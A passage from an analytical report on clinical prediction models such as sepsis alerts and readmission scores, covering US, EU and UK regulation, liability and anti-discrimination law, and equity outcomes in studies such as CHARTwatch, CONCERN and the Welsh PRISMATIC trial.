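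A good model card might have spared hospitals some trouble, for instance by showing that the sepsis cases in the training data for Epic's first sepsis model were identified from billing codes. But the rule set no minimum performance, so a vendor could disclose poor results and still sell the model. The rule also had little effect on models that hospitals built themselves.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven. One of the revisions deletes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date and the risk management requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress,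 *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors must provide the cards until then and may continue voluntarily afterwards.

ONC's main reason is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also thinks the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for HHS's rule against discrimination. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the proposal cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion in present value. That figure covers all the rule's changes, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

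A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some accepted that clinicians didn't read the cards but said that the people who needed them were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check models. This is a strong objection, because an AI committee may have used a card before approving a tool even if few clinicians on the wards read it. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the requirements as among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care.

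ONC was more receptive to comments on the 13 privacy and security criteria, which it had planned to drop but kept after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that welcomes the final rule, reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have little power to negotiate such features into contracts. Gayed argues that ONC was right to keep federal requirements for security, which buyers can't easily verify, and to let the market decide how vendors explain their AI. But a small hospital also can't easily verify what data a model was trained on, and it has no more power to negotiate for that information than for security features.

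ONC's reliance on other regulators also works better for the sepsis alert than for the readmission score. The FDA reviews the alert but probably not the score, so the rule against discrimination is the main federal protection left for patients affected by the score.

### What if the model disadvantages a group?

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as almost all US hospitals do. A 2024 HHS rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The term covers anything used to support clinical decisions, including a pen-and-paper score like NEWS2. It excludes billing and scheduling tools, so the provision doesn't cover a model used to double-book appointments that patients are likely to miss, although the general ban on discrimination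 still applies.

The provision bars a hospital from discriminating through its use of a tool. Since May 2025 it has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. These two duties cover most clinical models, because most use age or sex. But an input that only stands in for race, such as a zip code, doesn't by itself trigger them.

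What counts as "reasonable" depends on the hospital. HHS said in 2024 that it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. ONC removed the model cards partly because the discrimination rule protects patients, but under the third factor, a hospital that gets less information from its vendor may have to do less to comply with that rule.

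In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender identity discrimination as a form of sex discrimination, but it left the provision on decision support tools in place.

HHS itself then narrowed a different protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations used to also ban practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever the intention. A readmission score would have this effect, known as disparate impact, if it gave Black patients fewer home visits than equally ill white patients, even if it wasn't designed to disadvantage them. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under those regulations.

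The change has little direct effect on lawsuits, because the Supreme Court had already decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact. Only the government could enforce that part of the regulations. But patients can no longer ask HHS to act on such a complaint under Title VI, and hospitals have one less reason to look for unintended gaps.

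No court has settled what the change means for Section 1557, which borrows its prohibited grounds from Title VI and other civil rights laws. If "discrimination" now requires intent, a hospital could argue that an unintended gap in sensitivity isn't discrimination and that it has no legal duty to reduce the gap. But the 2024 provision requires hospitals to look for risks in tools they already use, which would make little sense if only deliberate discrimination counted.

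Suppose an audit finds that the sepsis alert catches 80% of cases among white patients and 65% among Black patients. The hospital could respond in several ways.

| Response | Does a patient's race affect that patient's care? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the model by race | No | Low, though a court may see the results |
| Lower the threshold for everyone | No | Low |
| Retrain the model on a better label | Not if race isn't an input | Low |
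| Lower the threshold for Black patients only | Yes | High |
| Recalibrate the scores by race | Yes | High |

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard makes a separate threshold for Black patients hard to defend, because the Court applied the same strict test under Title VI as under the Constitution. A hospital could reply that medicine differs from university admissions and that it is trying to detect disease equally well across groups. HHS said in 2024 that it wouldn't treat every use of race in a clinical tool as unlawful, but a hospital that relies on that statement now takes a considerable risk.

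The audit seems legally safe, since counting missed cases by race doesn't change anyone's treatment, and a hospital can't easily reduce discrimination it hasn't measured. The legal risk comes from finding a gap and doing nothing about it. Knowing about the gap doesn't prove intent to discriminate, because under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) a decision-maker must have acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. But a patient's lawyer could still use the audit to show that the hospital knew the alert was unreliable and kept using it. Some hospitals may therefore prefer not to audit, which would be bad for patients.

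Changing the threshold for everyone is legally safer, but even a neutral change may be unlawful if its purpose is to help one racial group. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that raised this question about admissions to a Virginia high school. Hospitals have more legal freedom to consider age and sex, which affect disease in well-established ways.

### Malpractice liability

If a patient is harmed, the clinician's liability depends mainly on ordinary negligence law. The patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician in that position and that this caused the harm. A prediction is one piece of evidence about what was reasonable. If only 20% of flagged patients have sepsis, a doctor who examines a flagged patient and decides against treatment may have acted reasonably, even if the patient turns out to have it. A doctor who never looks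 at the patient would be harder to defend. Following the alert isn't a complete defence either. A nurse who gives fluids to a dialysis patient because the protocol says so could still be negligent.

This gives clinicians an incentive to follow customary practice, even when an accurate model's prediction supports a different choice. But the standard can change. If most hospitals come to use a reliable sepsis alert, a court may eventually consider it negligent to ignore such an alert or to work without one.

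Hospitals can be liable for their employees' mistakes and, in many states, for their own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. A hospital that copied another hospital's alert threshold without testing it could face a claim for such carelessness. The EHR records when each alert appeared and who dismissed it, which gives patients' lawyers evidence they rarely had before.

Claims against the developer are less predictable because US courts disagree about whether software is a product under product liability law. The developer can also argue that the clinician made the final decision. FDA clearance is unlikely to protect the developer completely, because the Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Courts have decided few cases about clinical predictions so far, so hospitals' contracts with vendors often specify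 who pays.

### State laws

Most state AI laws for health care address chatbots or insurers. California, for example, requires a notice on AI-generated messages to patients about their health, and bars insurers from refusing care based on an algorithm alone. Neither requirement affects the sepsis alert or the readmission score, but another California law, in force since January 2026, affects both. It prevents anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

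Texas regulates hospitals more directly. Since January 2026, providers who use AI in a patient's care have had to tell the patient by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A hospital could probably meet this requirement for the sepsis alert with a general notice at admission, but patients would learn very little from it about what the model does. The same law bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it disparate impact alone doesn't prove that intent.

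Other states have kept liability for disparate impact. New Jersey adopted detailed regulations on it in December 2025, covering places open to the public as well as employers and landlords. California bans practices with a discriminatory effect in programmes that receive state funds. A hospital group with sites in Texas and New Jersey could therefore use the same readmission score in both states and face liability for an unintended gap between groups only in New Jersey.

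These laws can change quickly. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers first postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that mostly requires notices and explanations, starting in January 2027. In December 2025, the president also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, although an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

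### The European Union

The EU treats more prediction software as a medical device and reviews it more strictly. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb or III. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before the software is sold. The readmission score is a device if it guides treatment, but probably not if managers use it only to plan capacity.

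A hospital that builds its own model can avoid assessment by a notified body. The regulation lets health institutions make devices for their own patients if they can show that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. They also need a quality management system, and they must not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

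The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device and must be assessed by a notified body. It also lists certain uses as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for health services. The developer has to manage risks, check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital has to assign trained staff to that oversight and monitor the system in use. The Act permits developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

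None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as a sepsis alert | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The second date could become less important if a reform of the device rules, proposed by the European Commission in December 2025, is adopted. Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. Manufacturers complain that without this change they would have to satisfy two overlapping laws.

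EU law is also clearer about who is responsible for harm. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Under it, a patient who proves that a defect caused an injury doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. EU rules on racial equality cover health care and ban indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact.

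### The United Kingdom

Britain's device law dates from 2002 and follows older EU rules. It puts much diagnostic and predictive software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance without outside review. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move riskier software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. It also runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers test products under its supervision. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices already in use and report serious incidents.

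The National Health Service (NHS) has its own requirements, which in practice provide much of the scrutiny of software in low-risk device classes. In England, the manufacturer must meet one safety standard (DCB0129) and the organisation using the software must meet another (DCB0160). Each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards and what it has done about them. For a sepsis alert, the hospital's log might include a missed message or a nurse who takes the lack of an alert as reassurance. US law places no similar requirement on hospitals. NHS buyers also use a standard set of questions on clinical safety, data protection, security, interoperability and usability.

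The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination unless the organisation can justify the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies, including NHS hospitals, must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without satisfying themselves that it wasn't biased by race or sex. The court didn't accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. An NHS hospital that bought a sepsis model without asking how it performed in different groups would be open to the same criticism.

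### Do the rules delay useful tools or leave patients unprotected?

Regulatory delay can lead to avoidable deaths. If Kaiser's early warning programme prevents three deaths per 1,000 ward patients and would work as well elsewhere, then in a hospital with 10,000 ward patients a year, about 30 more would die for each year that regulation delayed it. Device review also suits these models poorly, because they need local adjustment and regular retraining, while a review assesses one version. Developers may avoid building a model that predicts 72 hours ahead if they can't tell whether its predictions count as "time-critical".

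The problem is worst for models that hospitals build themselves. The four US criteria depend on what the software does, so a hospital's own sepsis alert isn't exempt just because it isn't sold. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, made a proposal in 2026 for models built in academic hospitals. There is a good case for treating these models differently from commercial products. An academic hospital can test a model on its own patients, watch how staff use it and correct it within days. A mistake there also affects fewer people than one in a product used by hundreds of hospitals.

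But the people who built a model would also be judging it, and patients need protection from a bad sepsis alert whoever made it. The EU's exemption for health institutions, which replaces outside review with conditions, is a possible compromise. A route open only to academic hospitals would also not help small independent hospitals, which mostly depend on vendors.

The case for more regulation rests on what happened without it. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for three years before outsiders published its poor results from Michigan. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still question whether its 2026 guidance puts innovation ahead of safety, because risk scores that nobody has properly validated can harm patients. Hospitals don't reliably check the models themselves. Fewer than a third of independent hospitals that use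 predictive models have tested most of those models for bias.

Each side has a point, but about different models. US regulation is heaviest for urgent alerts, where a delay may do the most harm, and lightest for slower scores that decide who gets extra help. That makes sense if the main danger is a wrong decision in an emergency. But bias in a slower score can go unnoticed for years, as it did in care management. Requiring vendors of these slower scores to share validation results with the hospitals that buy them would cause very little delay. HTI-5 removes the rule that came closest to requiring this.

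## What happened to equity when hospitals deployed models

A model that passes an audit and complies with the law can still leave one group of patients worse off. To detect this, a hospital has to compare the groups' care and health before and after it starts using the model, or between wards with and without it. Few hospitals have published such a comparison. Churpek and colleagues note that, for most early warning scores now in use, nobody has tested even the predictions in important subgroups.

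### CHARTwatch in Toronto

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) studied 13,649 admissions to general internal medicine at St. Michael's Hospital. They compared November 2020 to June 2022, when CHARTwatch was sending alerts, with November 2016 to June 2020. They also followed 8,470 admissions to the heart, lung and kidney units, which got no alerts, and calculated afterwards which patients would have triggered one. The main outcome was death in hospital, excluding deaths under palliative care.

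| Non-palliative deaths | Before | After | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Units without alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28) |
| High-risk patients, general internal medicine | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46 to 1.02) |
| High-risk patients, units without alerts | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60 to 1.59) |

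Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) announced a significant 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths, but the confidence interval extends to 1.00, the value for no effect. When the researchers compared the change in general medicine with the change in other units, the relative risk was 0.79 (0.50 to 1.24), so the data are consistent with anything from a halving of deaths to an increase of about a quarter.

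The choice of outcome is also a problem. If some patients on CHARTwatch's daily list for the palliative care team moved to palliative care sooner and then died, the outcome would exclude their deaths even though nobody had lived longer.

Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) then looked at equity in a paper summarised in *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model*. They compared patients by age, sex, homelessness, their neighbourhood's material resources, and its share of racialised residents and newcomers. The neighbourhood measures stood in for income and race because the hospital had no reliable data on patients' race, gender identity or language.

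The model's sensitivity was similar in all these groups, but its specificity was lower among the oldest patients, so they had a higher rate of false alarms. A false alarm may lead staff to wake an older patient through the night for extra vital sign checks, or to start an unexpected conversation about dying.

After the launch, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and prescribed more antibiotics. Prescriptions of glucocorticoids, a type of steroid, rose significantly among men, people from better-resourced neighbourhoods, and people from neighbourhoods with fewer racialised residents and newcomers. That could be an early sign of unequal treatment, but a rise that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The smaller group may have had too few patients for a similar rise to be statistically significant.

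Neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed significantly in any subgroup, but this is almost uninformative because the subgroups were far too small. A study needs about 11,400 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 2.1% to 1.6%, and Verma and colleagues had only 13,649 across both periods. Colacci and colleagues also had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts, so they could not tell whether staff had responded more readily to alerts for some patients than for others.

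### Code status orders for homeless patients

The most striking change was in code status orders, which tell staff whether to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops and often how far other treatment should go. The share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while the share among other patients did not change significantly.

There are good reasons to welcome this. Without an order, staff will normally attempt resuscitation whatever the patient would have wanted. When a homeless patient can no longer speak, doctors may have no relative to call, so asking early matters more. Homeless patients also had fewer recorded orders to begin with. The CHARTwatch protocol encouraged staff to discuss the goals of care with every high-risk patient, so it may have prompted conversations that staff had been leaving out.

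But a count of orders doesn't show how many confirm that the patient wants full treatment and how many rule treatment out, or whether the patient took part in the decision. *Real-time prediction of COVID-19 related mortality using electronic health records* points out that doctors' judgements of a patient's prognosis and future quality of life affect how they present the situation to the family, and that both judgements are open to bias. A doctor who thinks a homeless patient has little to go home to could present resuscitation as pointless, and the patient's high CHARTwatch score would give that opinion some authority.

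These percentages may also come from very few patients, since 1 in 37 and 11 in 40 would give exactly the same figures. The hospital identified homeless patients from its own records using a validated algorithm, but records can miss many of them. Pita, McDowell and colleagues compared US health records with a homeless services database in *Homeless services data vs health records to recognize homelessness* and found that the records had potentially missed homelessness in 39.2% of cases.

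St. Michael's could settle much of this by reading the charts. If the orders limited treatment about as often for homeless patients as for equally ill housed patients, and the notes described a conversation, the rise would look like better care. If most of the orders limited treatment after only a brief note, the rise would be concerning. The rise is evidence that care changed, but it is unclear whether care improved.

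### CONCERN, a randomised trial

CONCERN is an early warning system that learns from how nurses keep records. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires every six, or withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. The model uses such patterns to set a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the EHR, updated every hour. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

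Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. Staff saw the icon in only 37 of them. The rules for escalating care were the same in both groups, so this trial comes closer than Kaiser's study to isolating the value of the prediction.

| | Icon shown | Usual care |
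|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778), a 36% reduction. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients, but this figure comes from the raw death rates, which exaggerate the effect somewhat because 12 of the 21 intensive care units happened to be in the usual-care group. The adjusted risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care was 25% higher with the icon. Rossetti and colleagues regard this as a benefit because early transfer can save lives.

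However, the researchers counted a death only if it was the first bad event of the stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. At the usual-care rates, the patients whose staff saw the icon would have had 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfer patients had died, they would account for less than half of the 133 fewer deaths.

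Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad outcome. As with CHARTwatch, earlier conversations about resuscitation could therefore have removed some deaths from the count.

### What the language result can bear

Lee, Cato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025), used the trial's data to look for differences by sex, race, ethnicity and primary language. They first checked the EHR's logs to see how often clinicians opened the screen that explains a patient's score, and found no significant difference between any of the groups. This is mildly reassuring about the attention each group received, but clinicians could see the coloured icon without opening the screen, and the logs don't record what they did next.

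The reduction in deaths was also similar in most groups, but it was larger among patients whose primary language was not English. Their hazard ratio was 0.419 (0.287 to 0.610), and the difference from English speakers was statistically significant (p = 0.0082). Together with the overall result, this implies a ratio of about 0.75 for English speakers.

Randomisation gives this finding more weight than any subgroup comparison in a before-and-after study, because patients who spoke other languages were on both kinds of unit. But language itself was not randomised, so the larger effect could come from something associated with it, such as which hospital patients used or what illnesses brought them in.

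It could also be luck. If the system's true effect were the same for everyone, testing four characteristics at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. A p-value of 0.0082 would remain significant after a strict correction for up to six tests, but Lee and colleagues may have run more, since race has several categories and they also tested usage. In the supplement to the trial's published version, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the researchers entered "N/A" under methods for subgroup analyses, so they probably hadn't originally planned the language comparison. The width of the confidence interval suggests the comparison involved only about 120 deaths. Subgroup effects that stand out in small samples usually shrink when someone repeats the study.

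A hazard ratio doesn't show whether a gap in deaths narrowed, either, because that depends on where the two groups started.

| Hypothetical death rates | Without CONCERN | With CONCERN |
|---|---|---|
| *If the groups start apart* | | |
| English speakers | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Other patients | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| *If the groups start level* | | |
| English speakers | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Other patients | 0.95% | 0.4% |

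In the upper half of the table, CONCERN closes the gap between the groups and slightly reverses it. In the lower half, the same ratios create a gap, although both groups gain.

The system might plausibly help patients who speak little English. *Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events*, a study of hospitalised children, cites earlier evidence that patients and families who use other languages have worse outcomes. Someone who can't explain a new symptom depends on staff noticing it. If a nurse notices that something is wrong and checks more often, the icon can show doctors that concern without anyone having to translate. *Reducing Rapid Response System Inequities for Non English Speaking Hospitalized Patients*, by Moore, Raff and colleagues at the University of North Carolina, similarly suggests that objective criteria and reliable interpreters may reduce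 delays in calling the rapid response team. But the system might not help if, for example, nurses on a ward spend less time with patients they can't talk to and so record less about them.

The language result is a good reason to test the same comparison in another trial, with the analysis fixed in advance. It isn't yet strong enough evidence for a hospital to buy CONCERN to reduce language gaps.

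### Heart failure readmissions in San Francisco

Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, a safety-net hospital, began its programme knowing that it had a racial gap in heart failure readmissions. In 2018, Black patients with heart failure had about 1.5 times the odds of an unplanned return within 30 days, after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses (odds ratio 1.49, 1.13 to 1.98). High readmission rates also put $1.2 million a year of the hospital's funding at risk. The hospital calls the programme "Reducing Racial Disparities for African American Patients with Heart Failure" in its *2024 Application Summary for Bernard J. Tyson National Award* (2024).

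Staff at a San Francisco safety-net hospital looked for causes before they chose a technology. Ornelas, Fadadu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap*, interviewed 11 patients and providers there and recommended changes including screening for social needs. The hospital's own analysis found that patients with both heart failure and methamphetamine use had the highest risk, and that treatment varied between doctors, sometimes because of bias.

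Lucas Zier, a cardiologist there, and colleagues describe what followed in *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025). The hospital used a checklist to standardise treatment and book every patient a follow-up within seven days. It also formed a "Heart Team" of specialists in heart failure, addiction, palliative care and social medicine. At first neither relied on a model. The checklist was on paper, and the team heard about patients by word of mouth. The hospital then built the checklist into its EHR and used Epic's readmission model to find the patients who most needed the team. The model was fairly ordinary, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a PPV of 21%. Its false alarms did limited damage because every heart failure patient got a referral, and a high score only gave that referral priority.

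Readmissions fell from 27.9% to 23.9%. Black patients' odds of readmission fell by 13% a year (odds ratio 0.87, 0.80 to 0.94), or about 43% over four years, and by 2022 their readmission rate no longer differed from that of heart failure patients overall. Their odds also fell faster than those of Black patients at five other Californian safety-net hospitals. Deaths fell too (hazard ratio 0.82, 0.68 to 0.99), which matters because a hospital can lower readmissions by making it harder for patients to return. But Zier and colleagues had no death data from the other hospitals and did not report deaths by race.

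The comparison hospitals make this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study. Still, San Francisco began with the highest readmission rate of the group, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also can't separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the programme. From the start, Zier's team considered a risk score necessary but not sufficient. In their 2025 paper they go further and advise hospitals without predictive AI to begin with automated checklists, which are simpler and have a large effect. The programme is therefore good evidence that a hospital can close a racial gap while using a prediction model, but much weaker evidence that the model closed the gap.

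### Missed appointments

Clinics can double-book patients who seem likely to miss an appointment, or help them attend. Suppose a clinic books two patients into the same slot, each with a 40% chance of not coming. A patient who does come has a 60% chance of finding the other there, and one of them then has to wait, so the patient's risk of an extra wait is 30%. If the clinic double-books 30% of its attending Black patients and 10% of the others, 9% of the Black patients and 3% of the others will have an extra wait, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

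Samorani and colleagues, in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), simulated appointment scheduling with data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments. When the software overbooked the slots of patients it predicted were most likely to miss their appointments, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients. Longer waits may also discourage patients from coming next time, which would make the model's predictions seem even more accurate.

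The researchers then set the software to minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group waited longest. This removed the disparity with little loss of efficiency for the clinic. However, the result came from a simulation. A US clinic that scheduled patients by race would also now run a legal risk. It could avoid that risk by limiting every patient's waiting time regardless of race, but would have to check how much of the disparity remained.

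Murray and colleagues (2020) described how the University of California, San Francisco, chose to help people attend instead, but they did not measure the effect on attendance. In a trial at MetroHealth, Tarabichi and colleagues (2023) randomised primary care appointments with a high predicted risk of being missed. Both groups received automatic reminders, and staff also phoned patients in one group. Fewer of the patients in that group missed their appointments, and the improvement was larger among Black patients. A phone call can't make up for a lack of public transport, but this is one of the few randomised results in which using a model helped a disadvantaged group more.

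### Null results and unanswered warnings

Telling doctors about a risk often doesn't change patients' outcomes, and when it doesn't, the model won't narrow gaps between groups, however fair its scores are. Zier and colleagues cite REVEAL-HF, a randomised trial that gave doctors an estimate of the risk of death within a year for patients in hospital with heart failure. The estimate came without advice on what to do and did not improve outcomes.

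Unequal responses by staff seem to be a fairly small problem, at least in primary care. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* examined alerts in one health system and found modest differences in response by patients' race. These differences shrank once the researchers adjusted for alert type, visit type and provider. But the adjustment may hide part of the problem. If some patients mostly come in during busy sessions, when staff dismiss more alerts, those patients get less help even if staff treat everyone within a session alike. The study also found that racial groups received different numbers and kinds of alerts.

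Two other models in use show signs of bias in their predictions, but there is no published evidence on whether this affected patients. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Byrd, 2023) found that measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and 19% worse for people who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. The Veterans Health Administration updates its Care Assessment Need scores every week to help primary care teams find veterans at risk of hospitalisation or death. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes a preliminary analysis in which the scores may have identified too few of the Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. The model doesn't use race, but age is its most influential input, and Black veterans die younger. Whether those veterans missed care depends on how their clinics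 used the scores.

### Why some gaps narrowed

The appointment studies suggest most clearly that the effect on equity depends on how hospitals use a prediction, because the prediction is nearly the same in all of them. Double-booking put the burden on Black patients, while phone calls helped them. But offering a useful service is not enough if the score directs it to the wrong patients, as happened with the care management algorithm, which predicted the wrong outcome.

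The San Francisco hospital had also measured the gap, investigated its causes and paid for services that addressed some of them, particularly addiction. It stood to lose money if readmissions stayed high. Any of these could have mattered more than the score. CONCERN had no extra services for people who spoke other languages, which suggests that an explicit equity aim may not always be necessary. However, that argument depends on a subgroup result that may not hold up.

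Standard protocols are another possible explanation. Zier and colleagues think their checklist left less room for bias, and the CHARTwatch pathway may have done the same for homeless patients. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving every ward the same scores, adding a fixed protocol on half of them, and comparing how the gaps changed.

The published cases are also a poor sample. The CHARTwatch, CONCERN and San Francisco evaluations all came from teams that included people who had built or run the programme. A hospital that finds a widening gap has little reason to publish it, especially when patients' lawyers could use the result. Suppose 100 hospitals each compare a model's effect in two groups, and the true effect is the same in both. About five will find a statistically significant difference by chance, and in two or three of those the disadvantaged group will seem to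 have gained more. If only those two or three hospitals publish, readers will conclude that models reduce inequity.

Even a well-run trial can have too few patients to show whether a model's effect differs between groups. If researchers split a trial's patients into two equal groups, the estimated effect in each group has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. It takes even more if one group is a small minority. CONCERN was large for a trial of this kind, with nearly 61,000 hospital stays, but it had only 446 deaths to divide among patient groups.

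Hospitals could get closer to the numbers they need by pooling results. Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* (2025) reports that the San Francisco team is developing a collaborative to share its methods with other safety-net hospitals. If the members agree beforehand which groups and outcomes to compare, and report every hospital's results, they could show whether the narrowing in San Francisco was specific to that hospital or those years.

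## Prediction models in public health and population programmes

The models discussed so far mostly score people who are in hospital or have booked an appointment. A health service can also score everyone registered with it, including people who feel well and haven't asked for help. When someone at home gets a high score, there is no nurse nearby to check on them. Staff have to write, phone or visit, and the person can ignore the letter or refuse the help offered.

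Rare outcomes are a bigger problem in population programmes than on a ward, because very few people in a whole population will have the outcome in any given month. Incomplete records are also a bigger problem. An inpatient with no medical history on file still has his blood pressure taken within the hour. But a man who has never told a doctor about his chest pain has much the same record as a healthy man, and it will stay that way until he seeks care.

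### The Welsh trial in which emergency admissions rose

Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, report one of the few randomised trials of scoring a whole population. It tested PRISM, which estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year from 37 variables, including past use of care and local deprivation. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, describes the idea behind it, which is that people at the highest risk need individual case management, those at the next level need disease management, and so on down to prevention for those at the lowest.

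The PRISMATIC trial took place in 32 general practices in south Wales with 230,099 patients. All the practices began without PRISM and received it in random order over a year, along with two hours of training and support from two local general practitioners (GPs). The Welsh government was also paying practices to prevent admissions. According to *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, practices had to list the 5% of patients at increased risk, review a tenth of that list and meet at least four times a year to discuss those patients. Practices in the trial did not have to start this work until they had PRISM.

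After PRISM was introduced, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Health care cost £76 more per patient per year, although the software and training cost only 11p per patient. There was no sign of a difference in deaths, and patients were slightly less satisfied. They also reported better physical health, but this result is hard to trust because the published table shows better physical scores for the patients at highest risk than for those at lowest risk.

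The effects by risk group are surprising.

| Patients, by predicted risk | Adjusted change in emergency admissions per 1,000 patients a year | Adjusted change in yearly cost per patient (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | +2 | +£61 (£38 to £84) |
| Next 15% | +53 | +£137 (£22 to £252) |
| Next 4.5% | −35 | +£134 (−£210 to £477) |
| Highest 0.5% | −63 | +£908 (−£810 to £2,625) |

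Snooks and colleagues conclude that admissions rose most among the patients at highest risk, but the table shows that admissions fell in the top two risk groups. Their conclusion is based on a logarithmic scale, which they used because a few patients have very many admissions. On that scale, going from no admissions to one counts for much more than going from five to six. Both results could be right if more high-risk patients were admitted at least once but fewer were admitted many times.

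### Why did it happen?

Snooks and colleagues suggest that PRISM and the payments alerted GPs to needs they had been missing and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. If so, some of the extra admissions may have been good care. GPs also had few alternatives to hospital. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams of nurses and other staff, but never did.

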